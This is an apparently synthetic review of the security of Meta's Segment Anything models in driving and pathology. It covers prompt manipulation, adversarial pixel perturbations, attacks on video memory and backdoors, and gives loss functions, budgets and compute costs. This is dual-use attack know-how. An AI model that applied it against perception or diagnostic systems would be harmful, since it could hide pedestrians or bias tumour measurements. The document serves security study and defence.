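# Security of promptable segmentation models in autonomous driving and digital pathology

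## How promptable segmentation models work and where they can be attacked

Image segmentation marks which pixels of an image belong to which object. The result for each object is a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel of the object and a 0 elsewhere. Unlike a bounding box, a mask gives the object's outline and area. Software that measures, counts or steers around objects often takes masks as input.

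Segmentation networks traditionally had a fixed list of classes. A network for street scenes might have labels for road, car and pedestrian, and would label a sofa lying in the lane as background or as the closest class on its list. Promptable segmentation models don't need such a list. Instead, a user or another program supplies a prompt (a point, a box, a rough mask or, in the newest models, a short phrase), and the model returns a mask for whatever the prompt indicates. The best known are Meta's Segment Anything models: SAM (2023), SAM 2 (2024) and SAM 3 (2025). The newest version as of October 2026 is SAM 3.1, a March 2026 update.

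Researchers have adapted these models to road scenes and to digital pathology, where the images are scans of tissue on glass slides. Others have shown that small, deliberate changes to the input or the weights can make masks vanish or move. Most of these attack studies used ordinary photographs and videos, so there is much better evidence on whether an attack works at all than on whether it would work on a car's camera or a slide scanner.

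### One image and one click

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) require SAM to return a valid mask for any prompt, even an ambiguous one. Their example is a point on a shirt, which could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM consists of an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. Many later variants build on this layout, according to the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025).

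The image encoder does most of the computation before the user clicks. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them. It outputs a 64×64 grid of feature vectors. *Towards Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reports that this grid is 16 times smaller than the input in each direction, so each cell represents a patch of 16×16 pixels. The encoder runs once per image, and any number of prompts can reuse the result.

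The prompt encoder turns the click into a vector by adding a numerical code for its position to a learned vector that marks the point as foreground (a click can also mark something to leave out). It encodes boxes in a similar way. For a rough mask, a few convolutions produce a grid, which the model adds cell by cell to the image features. Mintun and colleagues also tried free-text prompts, using the text encoder of CLIP, an older vision-language model, but only as a preliminary experiment.

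The mask decoder, a small network with two transformer blocks, then combines the image features with the prompt vectors. In each block, the prompt vectors exchange information among themselves and then with the image features, so the click's vector and the features near the shirt affect each other. The decoder then enlarges the feature grid and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Once the image features have been computed, the prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor in a web browser.

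A click on a shirt is ambiguous, because the user may want the shirt or the whole person. If the model could produce only one mask, training would push it towards an average of the two. SAM therefore produces three masks, usually for a whole, a part and a subpart, and estimates how accurate each one is. A program can keep the mask with the highest estimate or show all three.

All prompts draw on the same grid of image features, so damage to those features affects every later prompt. SAM also has no output that means "nothing here". If a click lands on the wrong object, SAM produces a mask of that object. The accuracy estimate does little to reveal the mistake, because it rates how well an outline fits some object, and a neat outline of the wrong object can score well.

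Mintun and colleagues designed SAM to work as a component of larger systems as well as interactively. For example, a developer can use the boxes from a cat detector as prompts, and the combination outlines cats. SAM can also run without a particular target by using a regular grid of 32×32 points as prompts, after which software discards low-quality and duplicate masks. Nobody looks at the prompts in either arrangement, so a problem that a person at a screen would notice could be missed.

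### Video and the memory bank

Segmenting video frame by frame with the original SAM took annotators an average of 37.8 seconds per frame, according to *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024). SAM 2 needs a prompt on only one frame, usually the first, and carries the mask forward to later frames. This process, called frame propagation, depends on a memory bank that stores features from earlier frames. A user can correct the mask by adding prompts on any other frame.

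For each new frame the image encoder computes features as before. A step called memory attention then compares those features with the memory bank. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, write it in simplified form as

A = softmax(F · Bᵀ) · B + F

where F holds the features of the current frame and B the stored ones. The product F · Bᵀ scores how closely each location in the new frame resembles each stored location. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the stored features goes on top of the current ones. Locations that look like the remembered object come out strongly marked. The mask decoder works from A instead of from F, with a fresh prompt if there is one, and an additional output estimates whether the object is on the frame at all. Objects in videos go behind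 things, so SAM 2 needed the "not here" answer that SAM lacks.

Last, a memory encoder merges the predicted mask with the frame's features and stores the result in the memory bank for later frames. *Lean-SAM2* (2026) describes the whole process as a recurrent read, decode and write loop. Unlike with separate images, the model's prediction on frame 10 of a video becomes part of the input on frame 11, whether or not the prediction was right.

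SAM 2's memory bank is small. Ravi and colleagues specify one queue for recent frames, another for prompted frames, and a list of compact vectors that summarise the object. *TinySAM 2* (2026) describes the usual configuration, in which the bank always keeps the prompted first frame along with the six most recent frames, dropping the oldest of those six when a new one arrives. At 30 frames a second, six frames cover a fifth of a second. The first frame is therefore the main lasting record of what the user meant, and Shen and colleagues call it a permanent anchor. A single image has no earlier frames, so the bank is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM.

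### Phrases and the presence score

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image or video. A user can also draw a box around one example, and the model then searches for others like it. Clicks, boxes and masks that pick out a single object still work as in SAM 2.

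A detector handles phrases. One encoder processes the image and another the text, and a fusion stage adjusts the image features according to the phrase. Learned queries then propose candidates, each with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase. The design resembles earlier phrase-driven detectors but adds a single presence score for the whole image, which *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) defines as the probability that the requested concept exists anywhere in the scene.

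Carion and colleagues introduced it because recognising a thing and locating it pull in different directions. Recognition benefits from the context of the entire image, while each query does better when it concentrates on one place. So the presence score covers recognition, and the queries only have to estimate whether they match on the assumption that the concept is there. The final score of candidate i is a product, which Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, write as

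sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

with ℓᵢ the raw score of the candidate, p the raw presence score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Because the presence score multiplies every match score, an attacker who can lower it can remove every mask at once. For example, if three buses on a street have match scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a presence score of 0.95 gives products of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.67, all above the cut-off of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their evaluation. Lowering the presence score to 0.5 reduces the products to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, so all three buses disappear from the output even though their outlines are unchanged. The presence token does help in normal use. In an ablation, adding it raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.77 to 0.82.

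In video, the detector runs on each frame while a tracker with a SAM 2-style memory carries existing masks forward. The software matches detections to tracked masks by overlap, starts a new track for any unmatched detection, and suppresses tracks that detections rarely confirm. On every 16th frame, it also re-initialises the tracker from the detector's mask if the detector's and tracker's masks overlap by at least 0.8 and both scores exceed 0.8. It also resets a track whose box has drifted away from the best-matching detection. SAM 2 has no such repair mechanism and depends on a user to correct it. However, the detector and tracker share one image encoder, so corrupted image features reach both and weaken the detector's value as a check on the tracker.

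Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) announcement describes the update as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3. SAM 3.1 tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, while SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each. For videos with a moderate number of objects, this raises the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second on one data-centre GPU.

### Scoring a mask

Attack papers report their results as a drop in some accuracy score, so the scores need definitions. Suppose an object's true mask has 1,000 pixels, the model's predicted mask has 800, and the two masks share 700.

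Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between two masks by the total area they cover. For masks of 1,000 and 800 pixels that overlap by 700, the total area is 1,000 + 800 − 700 = 1,100 pixels, so IoU is 700 / 1,100 = 0.64. The Dice coefficient, which is common in medical imaging, divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas, which gives 1,400 / 1,800 = 0.78. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both metrics rank masks in the same order, but Dice is higher except at 0 and 1. A Dice of 0.78 in a pathology paper and an IoU of 0.64 in a driving paper can therefore describe the same degree of overlap. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over many masks, objects or classes.

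Both measures depend only on the number of pixels, not on where they lie. The 300 pixels that the prediction missed could be a thin ragged rim or an entire leg. Video benchmarks therefore often use J&F, the average of a region score J, which is IoU, and a contour score F. F is the harmonic mean of the share of the predicted outline that lies close to the true one and the share of the true outline that lies close to the predicted one. If those shares are 0.8 and 0.6, F is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.69. With J at 0.64, J&F is 0.66, which papers usually print as 66.

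Phrase prompts need a metric that also penalises wrong answers about whether the concept is present. Carion and colleagues use cgF1, which multiplies a score for the masks on images that contain the concept by a correlation coefficient for how well the model predicts its presence. In one of their tests, SAM 3 scored 65.9 and 0.82 on these two factors, giving a cgF1 of 54.0. An attack can lower cgF1 by reducing either factor. Papers on SAM 3 also report average precision (AP), which summarises how many of the candidates are correct as the score threshold varies.

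None of these models scores perfectly, even when it is not under attack. Carion and colleagues compared the three generations on 37 image datasets, using mIoU, and on two video benchmarks, DAVIS17 and the harder MOSEv2, using J&F.

| Model | One click (mIoU) | Five clicks (mIoU) | DAVIS17 (J&F) | MOSEv2 (J&F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 58.5 | 82.1 | – | – |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 47.9 |
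| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 85.1 | 92.2 | 60.3 |

SAM 2.1 is the improved release of SAM 2. A model that scores 66 from a single click has substantial error even without an attack, much of it from ambiguity that further clicks resolve. A score of 40 under attack indicates far more damage on DAVIS17, where the clean model scores above 90, than on MOSEv2.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the model fail. Random noise of the same size usually has little effect. The perturbation works because it changes many pixels at once in the directions that most affect the model's output.

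The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value. Digital images usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 allows each number to rise or fall by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Nobody would notice this change in a single pixel, but at SAM 3's resolution of 1008×1008, the attacker can adjust about three million numbers together. Wang and colleagues use 8/255 as their main setting and Shen and colleagues use 10/255, so their results are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

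Some perturbations work on only one image, while a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that works on many images, frames or prompts. Universal perturbations are far more practical for an attacker, who can compute the pattern beforehand and then only has to add it to the input during the attack. They are weaker than perturbations made for one image because the same pattern has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

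In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show whether slightly increasing each pixel value would make the output better or worse. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker runs the model, measures how good the masks still are, moves every pixel value a little in the harmful direction, reduces any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read the weights, but can send inputs and study the outputs, or compute the perturbation on a similar model in the hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

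A backdoor attack tampers with the model rather than the input. During training, an attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured pattern. On images without the trigger, the model can perform as well as an unaltered model, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

White-box access is hardly a demanding assumption for the base models of the Segment Anything family, because Meta gives the weights away. SAM was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Ravi and colleagues released the SAM 2 checkpoints along with the training code. For the newer models, the *SAM 3.1* and *facebook/sam3* download pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, require visitors to log in and share contact details. This does not appear to deter many people, since the SAM 3.1 page showed 79,176 downloads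 in a month.

Optimising the perturbation also takes little computation. Wang and colleagues used 100 public images with two updates per image, about 200 steps in all, on a single workstation graphics card. Shen and colleagues used the same model of card for a longer run of ten passes over a public video dataset. A university group or a moderately determined individual can do this.

SAM's public weights do not give an attacker white-box access to a finished product, because a vehicle supplier or pathology software company that builds on the model may fine-tune it on its own data, compress it to fit smaller hardware or replace the decoder. The deployed weights then differ from the public ones, and the attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from the public model to the product. Transfer is probably easier if the company leaves the released image encoder unchanged and trains only the parts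 around it, since the attacker can still compute exact gradients for the encoder, the largest component. The product's owner should know which of these cases applies, but an outsider often will not.

### Four entry points

Attackers can reach a promptable model through its prompt, input pixels, video memory, or weights and training data. Each route requires a different kind of access.

To attack through the prompt, an attacker must be able to change the click, box or phrase, or influence whatever produces it. Crude interference doesn't require the model's weights, since anyone who can edit a box can shift it by twenty pixels. If a detector supplies the boxes, the attacker only has to fool the detector and may not need to know which segmentation model uses them. Carion and colleagues also describe using a multimodal language model to write the phrases for SAM 3, so text that causes the language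 model to write the wrong phrase can change what SAM 3 segments. A bad prompt can affect more of the output with each generation. A bad click in SAM spoils one mask, a bad first prompt in SAM 2 can set the wrong target for a whole video, and in SAM 3 one phrase controls the segmentation of every instance in every frame.

To alter the pixels, an attacker needs write access to the image somewhere between the sensor and the model, for instance in a camera's software or on the server that stores the files. The attacker also needs the model's weights, a similar model to compute on, or a very large number of queries. Knowing the prompt is unnecessary because the image encoder finishes before the prompt comes in. With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't need to see the image in advance either. Someone without access to the data path could put a printed pattern in front of the camera.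 The 8/255 budget does not apply to such a pattern, which changes a small region by a large amount and has to work at different distances, viewing angles and light levels. Experiments that perturb digital files therefore provide little evidence about attacks with printed patterns.

The model fills its video memory bank from the frames and masks it processes, so an attacker who can alter frames can also alter the memory. This requires the same access as a pixel attack, but the effect also depends on timing. The prompted frame stays in the bank permanently, so a single change to it can have a lasting effect. An attacker who starts later would probably have to keep perturbing frames, because the clean prompted frame remains in the bank and other entries drop out after six frames. Writing to the bank directly would require control of the running program, and an attacker with that control could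 simply replace the masks.

An attacker who tampers with weights or training data needs no access to the victim's images or prompts when the model runs, beyond getting the trigger into view. The attacker must instead persuade the victim beforehand to load a doctored checkpoint or train on doctored examples. The SAM 3.1 page alone lists 12 fine-tuned checkpoints and 7 quantised ones, which store the weights at lower precision. Meta reports that SAM 3 adapts quickly to new subjects from small amounts of annotated data. This helps a laboratory with a few hundred labelled images, but it also helps an attacker who can add doctored images to the set. Ten doctored images would make up 5 percent of a 200-image dataset, compared with about 0.0002 percent of the 5.2 million images in SAM 3's main high-quality training set. Other factors also affect whether a backdoor takes hold, but this difference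 suggests that a small fine-tuning dataset is an easier target.

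## Errors and attacks through the prompt

A promptable model cannot detect whether a prompt reflects what anyone intended, so software that uses one should treat prompts as untrusted input, just as a website should treat text typed into its forms. A bad prompt may come from a well-meaning user whose box happens to produce a poor mask, an attacker who chooses a box to cause damage, or another program, such as a detector, that makes a mistake. Average results over many people describe honest users well enough, but an attacker will look for the worst case. When a program writes the prompts, its mistakes carry over into the masks however good the segmentation model is.

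### Unlucky clicks and boxes

Most benchmarks simulate users instead of recruiting them. They usually place each click at the centre of the largest error in the current mask. *RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) checked this rule against 475,544 real clicks. Crowd workers saw a picture, then the target object alone on a grey background, then the picture again, and clicked. When the simulated clicks came from a model trained to predict where people click, segmentation models needed 5 to 29 percent more clicks to reach an IoU of 90 percent than under the usual rule. For the largest version of SAM, the increase was 6 to 8 percent.

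A bad click in this test only adds time, because the simulated user keeps correcting the mask. An automatic pipeline often gets only one attempt. Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, tested single attempts with boxes, which tend to give a better first mask than clicks. They hired 2,500 annotators, half on desktop computers and half on phones, to draw 25,000 boxes on 500 images, 50 from each of ten datasets. Fifty people drew a box around each object. For each image, an annotator saw the whole image for three seconds and the target alone for another three, then drew the box from memory.

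On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the smallest version of SAM averaged an IoU of 80.8 percent with these boxes. For a typical object, the standard deviation between users was 16 points. The large version of SAM 2.1 averaged 85.5 percent with a standard deviation of 13 points. Across all models and datasets, the spread was about 15 points. Participants had just seen exactly what to outline. In real use, people may also have to decide which object is meant and where a blurred edge ends, which probably adds further errors.

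Carelessly drawn boxes explain little of the variation in mask quality. On most datasets, the rank correlation between box quality and mask quality averaged no more than 0.4. A program that rejects untidy boxes would therefore accept many boxes that produce bad masks and reject many that work.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, tested randomly shifted prompts instead of human ones. On DUTS, a set of photographs with conspicuous objects, moving the edges of each box by up to 10 percent of its shorter side lowered SAM's weighted F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 0.920 to 0.894, and SAM 2's from 0.929 to 0.857. Shifting clicks by up to 10 pixels lowered SAM's score by 6 percent and SAM 2's by about 4 percent. On photographs of industrial defects, some shifts improved the results. Zhao and colleagues interpret the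 tiny variation between repeated runs as a sign of high sensitivity, but effects on individual images average out over thousands of images, so this variation is weak evidence of either high or low sensitivity.

Hardening a model against poor images does not necessarily help it with poor boxes. RobustSAM, a variant of SAM for degraded images, scored lower than SAM of the same size on users' boxes in all ten datasets. On COCO, its largest version averaged 61.5, compared with 85.1 for SAM. With perfect boxes on the same images, it scored 65 against SAM's 89, so most of the deficit is not caused by how people draw boxes. RobustSAM's scores varied less between users than SAM's, but this does not necessarily show robustness to poor boxes, because consistently mediocre scores also vary little.

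### The worst box a person might draw

Random tests can miss rare failures, but testing every box is impractical because a 1024×1024 image allows about a trillion combinations of the four box coordinates. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko and colleagues fixed the centre of the box on the object and varied only height and width, which still took about a million runs per object. They found large regions of box sizes that gave good masks, but these regions had abrupt edges and small holes. In some places, a one-pixel change in box size turned a good mask into a poor one. They attribute this to overfitting, because developers train these models on boxes that fit the true mask tightly, with only a little random jitter. That seems likely, although they did not test it by retraining a model on boxes drawn by people.

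An attacker can find prompts that produce bad masks without an exhaustive search. The model's output changes smoothly enough with the prompt coordinates to compute gradients, so the attacker can move the prompt in a direction that worsens the mask without changing the image or weights. *TETRIS* (Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues, 2024) did this with clicks. Antonov and colleagues cite the result as evidence that moving slightly away from the standard click can cause a large drop in quality. However, some of the clicks *TETRIS* found lay exactly on an object's boundary, where people rarely click.

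A search over boxes has a similar problem, since the easiest way to ruin a mask is to move the box off the object altogether. BREPS therefore penalises boxes that people would be unlikely to draw. It measures how far a box B is from the tight box T, the smallest box that contains the true mask, with a quantity known as the CIoU loss:

X = 1 − IoU(B, T) + d²/c² + αv

Here d is the distance between the two centres, c is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both, and αv penalises different proportions. Suppose the tight box is 200×100 pixels and a user draws a 220×110 box with the same centre. The IoU is 20,000 / 24,200 = 0.83, the other terms are zero, and X is 0.17. The 25,000 human boxes roughly follow a gamma distribution in X, with shape 1.789 and scale 0.121, so the average is 0.22.

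Starting from the tight box, the search takes 50 gradient steps to minimise

D(B) − λ · log p(X)

where D is the Dice overlap between the model's mask and the true one, p is the gamma density, and λ is 0.1. A lower D means a worse mask, and a higher p means a more ordinary box. For the smallest SAM this takes less than two seconds on a data-centre GPU.

A statistical test could not distinguish human boxes from random samples of this distribution (p = 0.39). But the realism term depends only on X, and a box that is too large can have the same X as one that is too far left, even if people make one of these errors much more often. The search finds boxes that are about as far from the tight box as human ones, but not necessarily boxes that people would draw.

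The following table gives the IoU in percent with the tight box and with the worst box found. ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and BUID contains breast ultrasound images.

| Model | COCO, tight | COCO, worst | ADE20K, tight | ADE20K, worst | BUID, tight | BUID, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest | 87.0 | 67.7 | 79.9 | 42.3 | 77.6 | 55.9 |
| SAM, largest | 87.5 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 49.2 | 75.3 | 58.9 |
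| SAM 2.1, tiny | 86.9 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 22.7 | 77.6 | 43.9 |
| SAM 2.1, large | 87.8 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 23.4 | 80.2 | 49.0 |

Across all 15 models and ten datasets, the average drop was about 30 points. SAM 2.1 lost much more than SAM, even though the two did almost equally well on COCO with users' boxes (85.5 for the large SAM 2.1 and 85.1 for the largest SAM). Tests with ordinary users alone would therefore not reveal this difference. The ranking does not hold for every kind of prompt, since in the RClicks tests SAM 2 was usually less affected than SAM by where people clicked.

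### Medical scans

Three of the ten BREPS datasets are medical, and none contains pathology slides. ACDC contains MRI scans of the heart, BUID contains breast ultrasound images, and MedScribble combines a few samples each from several medical datasets. With boxes drawn by users, the middle-sized SAM averaged 84 percent on the heart scans, 63 percent on the ultrasound images and 54 percent on the mixed set, and the standard deviation between users was 9 to 10 points. The large SAM 2.1 scored 79, 68 and 54 percent.

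Specialised medical models were not reliably better. MedSAM, a version of SAM fine-tuned on medical images, averaged 63 on breast ultrasound, compared with 61 for the smallest SAM. On the heart scans, MedSAM scored 40 and the smallest SAM scored 83.

It is hard to say what this means for tissue slides, because the annotators were crowd workers who had seen the correct region, whereas a pathologist has to decide where a tumour ends. Many targets in pathology are also small. If a nucleus is 30 pixels wide and the user draws the box 3 pixels too far out on every side, the box has an IoU of 0.69 with the tight box. For an object 300 pixels wide, the same error gives an IoU of 0.96. Careless boxes could therefore matter more for nuclei than for organs, but confirming this would require measurements on slides. Road scenes would also need their own measurements, because the general datasets in BREPS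 are not driving datasets.

### Spoiling and cleaning a set of clicks

Some systems give SAM dozens of points at once, each marking either the object or the background. In *Attack for Defense*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to corrupt such a set of points and another to repair it. The process starts with ideal points, placed at regular intervals using the true mask. The attacking agent activates additional points and is rewarded when the Dice score falls. The defending agent then removes points and is rewarded when the score recovers. Both learn by trial and error, using a graph of image patches that records how similar the patches look and how far apart they are.

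Liu and colleagues trained the agents on 1,000 images of varied objects, then applied them to other datasets without retraining. The scores are mIoU in percent. In feature matching, software places the points by looking for patches that resemble the object in a reference image.

| Points given to SAM | PASCAL VOC (photographs) | ISIC (skin lesions) | Kvasir (colon polyps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 69.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
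| Ideal, then attacked | 21.5 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Attacked, then cleaned | 63.5 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Feature matching | 34.8 | 55.0 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, then cleaned | 60.3 | 64.2 | 44.9 |

The attacking agent learns from the quality of SAM's masks and does not need the model's gradients, so hiding the weights would not stop this kind of attack. However, the agent's reward does not require the prompt points to be plausible, so a person looking at them might notice that something is wrong.

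The cleaning results are encouraging for accidental errors but weaker as evidence of security. Liu and colleagues tested the defender against the same attacker it had trained against, and did not test an attacker who knows about the defender and adapts to it. The defender can also only delete points, so it cannot help when the prompt is a single bad box. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle when the initial points are extremely poor.

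### What prompt access is worth to an attacker

If nobody checks the prompts, an attacker gains little from optimising a box instead of simply moving it. Optimisation becomes useful when a reviewer or a filter would catch an obviously misplaced box, because the optimised box still surrounds the object and looks like ordinary human imprecision. Unlike the pixel attacks that work whatever the prompt, it also leaves the image file unchanged, so a checksum on the image would not reveal it.

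An attacker's larger advantage is probably control over the errors. Accidental errors fall on random objects and partly cancel out when software averages many measurements, but an attacker can target the same objects every time. In principle, the attacker could also make every mask too small, which would bias a measured tumour area rather than just add noise. The BREPS search does not demonstrate this because it only reduces overlap with the true mask, but changing its objective to reward smaller masks would be easy.

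The BREPS search is harder to carry out than moving a box by hand because it needs the model's weights and the true mask, although an attacker could probably use the model's own mask from a good prompt instead of the true one. The search also takes two seconds per object, or 60 frames of video at 30 frames a second. That is far too slow for live video but fast enough for stored slides or images queued for annotation.

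In many systems, someone who can edit prompts can also edit the masks directly and doesn't need to attack through the prompt. The attack makes more sense for someone who can edit only the prompts. For example, an annotation contractor might draw boxes in a tool that uses SAM to produce masks, which might later become training labels for another model.

### Prompts from another model

In a fully automatic pipeline, a detector usually supplies the box prompts. If it misses a pedestrian, the segmentation model receives no prompt for that person and produces no mask. If it reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow, SAM will still outline something. If it puts the wrong label on a good box, the result is a neat mask with the wrong label. An attacker who fools the detector can cause any of these failures.

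Detector boxes can also be less precise than human ones. Detection benchmarks often accept a box if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A box that barely passes has a CIoU loss of 0.5 or more. According to the gamma curve from BREPS, only about 6 percent of human boxes are that far off. A detector with a good benchmark score may therefore regularly produce boxes that a person would rarely draw.

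Automatic prompts can make segmentation much less accurate. On colon polyps, points placed by feature matching gave an mIoU of 21.5 with no attack, less than half the score of ideal points under attack. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop when they derived each prompt from SAM's own mask on the previous video frame. In one set of colonoscopy videos, boxes based on the true masks gave a Dice score of 0.93, and boxes based on the previous prediction gave 0.08. Neither experiment used a detector, so the loss in a particular pipeline could be much smaller, and its developers would have to measure it with their own detector's boxes.

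Tests that use tight boxes from the true masks leave out all of these errors because they give the model the exact extent of the object, which a user or detector would first have to find. People almost never draw such a box, and the fitted gamma density is zero at X = 0. Replacing tight boxes with users' boxes lowered the IoU of SAM and SAM 2.1 by roughly 4 to 6 points, averaged over the ten BREPS datasets.

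When a detector supplies the boxes, the objects it misses lower the score further. Suppose a model scores 0.87 with tight boxes and 0.82 with a detector's boxes on the objects the detector finds, which are 90 out of 100. Counting the ten missed objects as zero gives an average of 0.74. This still overstates performance because it ignores any masks the pipeline produces for objects that do not exist.

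## Image perturbations that work whatever the click or box

An attacker who alters an image before it reaches SAM usually can't know where the user will click or which box a detector will supply. The first published attack on SAM required this knowledge. Over the next year and a half, researchers removed that requirement, and then the need to see the image in advance. This work dates from 2023 and 2024 and targets the original SAM and closely related models. The results are out of date for SAM 2 and SAM 3, but the ideas behind them are still relevant. Most of the test images were everyday photographs.

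### Erasing the mask of one known click

SAM's decoder gives every pixel a score. Pixels with positive scores form the mask, and the rest are background. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, computed perturbations that push these scores below zero for one particular click. With x for the image, δ for the perturbation, p for the prompt and S for the scores, the attack minimises

L(p, x + δ) = ‖max(S(p, x + δ), −10) + 10‖²

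while changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Background pixels usually score around −10, so the attack aims for that value. A pixel that scores 6 adds (6 + 10)² = 256 to the sum and a pixel at −4 adds 36, so the attack concentrates on the pixels that SAM is most confident about. A pixel at −15 adds nothing, because the formula first raises it to −10. Without this clipping, the attack would waste effort on pulling such pixels back up.

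Zhang and colleagues compared SAM's masks before and after the attack, so an untouched image has an mIoU of 100 percent. The attack reduced mIoU to 4.9 percent, or to 16.4 percent without the clipping.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the altered images and clicked somewhere else. The mIoU was 42 percent, so SAM often still produced a usable mask. The attack computes gradients only from the scores for the chosen click, so it isn't optimized to damage image features that matter only to other clicks. They suggest that the perturbation works mainly around the chosen click because the mask forms there.

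If they are right, clicks near the chosen one should fail too. Shen, Li and Wang (2024) tested this in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*. They aimed Attack-SAM at the centre of a rectangle a third of the image's width and height, then clicked at random points inside it. At 8/255, the mIoU was 4.3 percent. A perturbation tuned to one click therefore seems to make nearby clicks fail, while more distant clicks often still work.

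### From many clicks to none

One remedy is to attack many clicks together by minimising the sum of L(pₖ, x + δ) over clicks p₁ to pₖ. When Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 clicks spread over the image, the mIoU for a new click fell from 42 to 12 percent. With 400 clicks, it fell to 10 percent. The attacker no longer has to know the click, but has to run the decoder for every click in the set. The set contains only points, so covering boxes as well would mean adding many more prompts.

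Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, left the prompts out altogether. Because every prompt relies on the same image features, they attacked the image encoder's output directly, by maximising

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

where E(x) stands for the features of image x. The formula contains no prompt and no mask. The attacker only makes the features of the altered image as different as possible from those of the original, and doesn't need the decoder at all.

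This could have failed, because features can change a lot in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. Croce and Hein tested it on 100 images from ADE20K with 589 objects, clicking once deep inside each object. They compared SAM's masks with the dataset's own, so even the score on clean images is well below 100. The universal perturbation in the table is a single pattern computed on 100 other ADE20K images.

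| Perturbation budget | Made for each image (mIoU, %) | Universal (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 1/255 | 16.7 | 59.0 |
| 2/255 | 11.6 | 45.1 |
| 4/255 | 9.4 | 20.1 |
| 8/255 | 7.3 | 11.2 |

A budget of 1/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by one step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. That is enough to ruin most masks if the attacker computes the perturbation for that specific image. A universal perturbation of the same size has almost no effect, but at 8/255 most of the gap between the two has closed. Saving a photograph as a JPEG often changes pixel values by more than one step, so the per-image result at 1/255 may be the most fragile in the table in practice.

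The perturbations also disrupted segmentation from box prompts. In the examples that Croce and Hein show, SAM often returned an almost empty mask, or marked everything in the box except the object. The masks stayed accurate only when the box enclosed the entire image and the correct mask was the background. When SAM segmented the whole image without a particular target, it still found some large areas of uniform colour under the smallest perturbations, but missed them under larger ones.

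In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) also propose this approach as a way for image owners to stop others from cutting objects out of their pictures. This requires perturbations that work on any promptable model. Lu and colleagues found that perturbations made for single prompts differ greatly from one another and transfer poorly, so they attacked the encoder features instead. If such protection became common, altered images could end up in annotation projects without anyone intending an attack.

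### Imposing a chosen mask

A wrong mask that looks reasonable is harder to notice than a missing one, so an attacker may prefer to choose what SAM draws. Zhang and colleagues did this by replacing the goal of −10 everywhere with high scores inside a chosen shape and low scores outside it. A click on a dog then produced a circle or a square elsewhere in the image, or the outline of a cow from another photograph. They also enlarged a mask until it filled the whole image. Their evidence consists of example pictures, some of which contain stray patches or remnants of the original mask.

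These perturbations were again tuned to a known click. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, compared the two ways of removing this limit. They wanted a click anywhere on the altered image to produce the same mask as it would on a chosen target image. Success therefore means high overlap with the target's mask, the reverse of the earlier experiments.

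With 100 training clicks, the overlap was 58 percent on those clicks and 47 percent on new ones. Adding clicks narrowed the gap between the two, but it also lowered the score on the training clicks, since a change that helped one click could hurt another. Zheng and colleagues then dropped the decoder and minimised

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖²

so that the altered image would have nearly the same features as the target image. At the same budget of 8/255, this raised the overlap on new clicks to 76 percent. The encoder attack is simpler and also works better, probably because it has one consistent goal where the other method has a hundred competing ones.

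The attacker has less control in exchange, because matching features imposes everything in the target image. Changing a single mask while leaving the others correct would require a target image with exactly that content. Neither group tried a subtle error, such as an outline a few pixels inside the true edge. Such an error would be more useful than turning a dog into a cow for someone who wants to bias a measurement.

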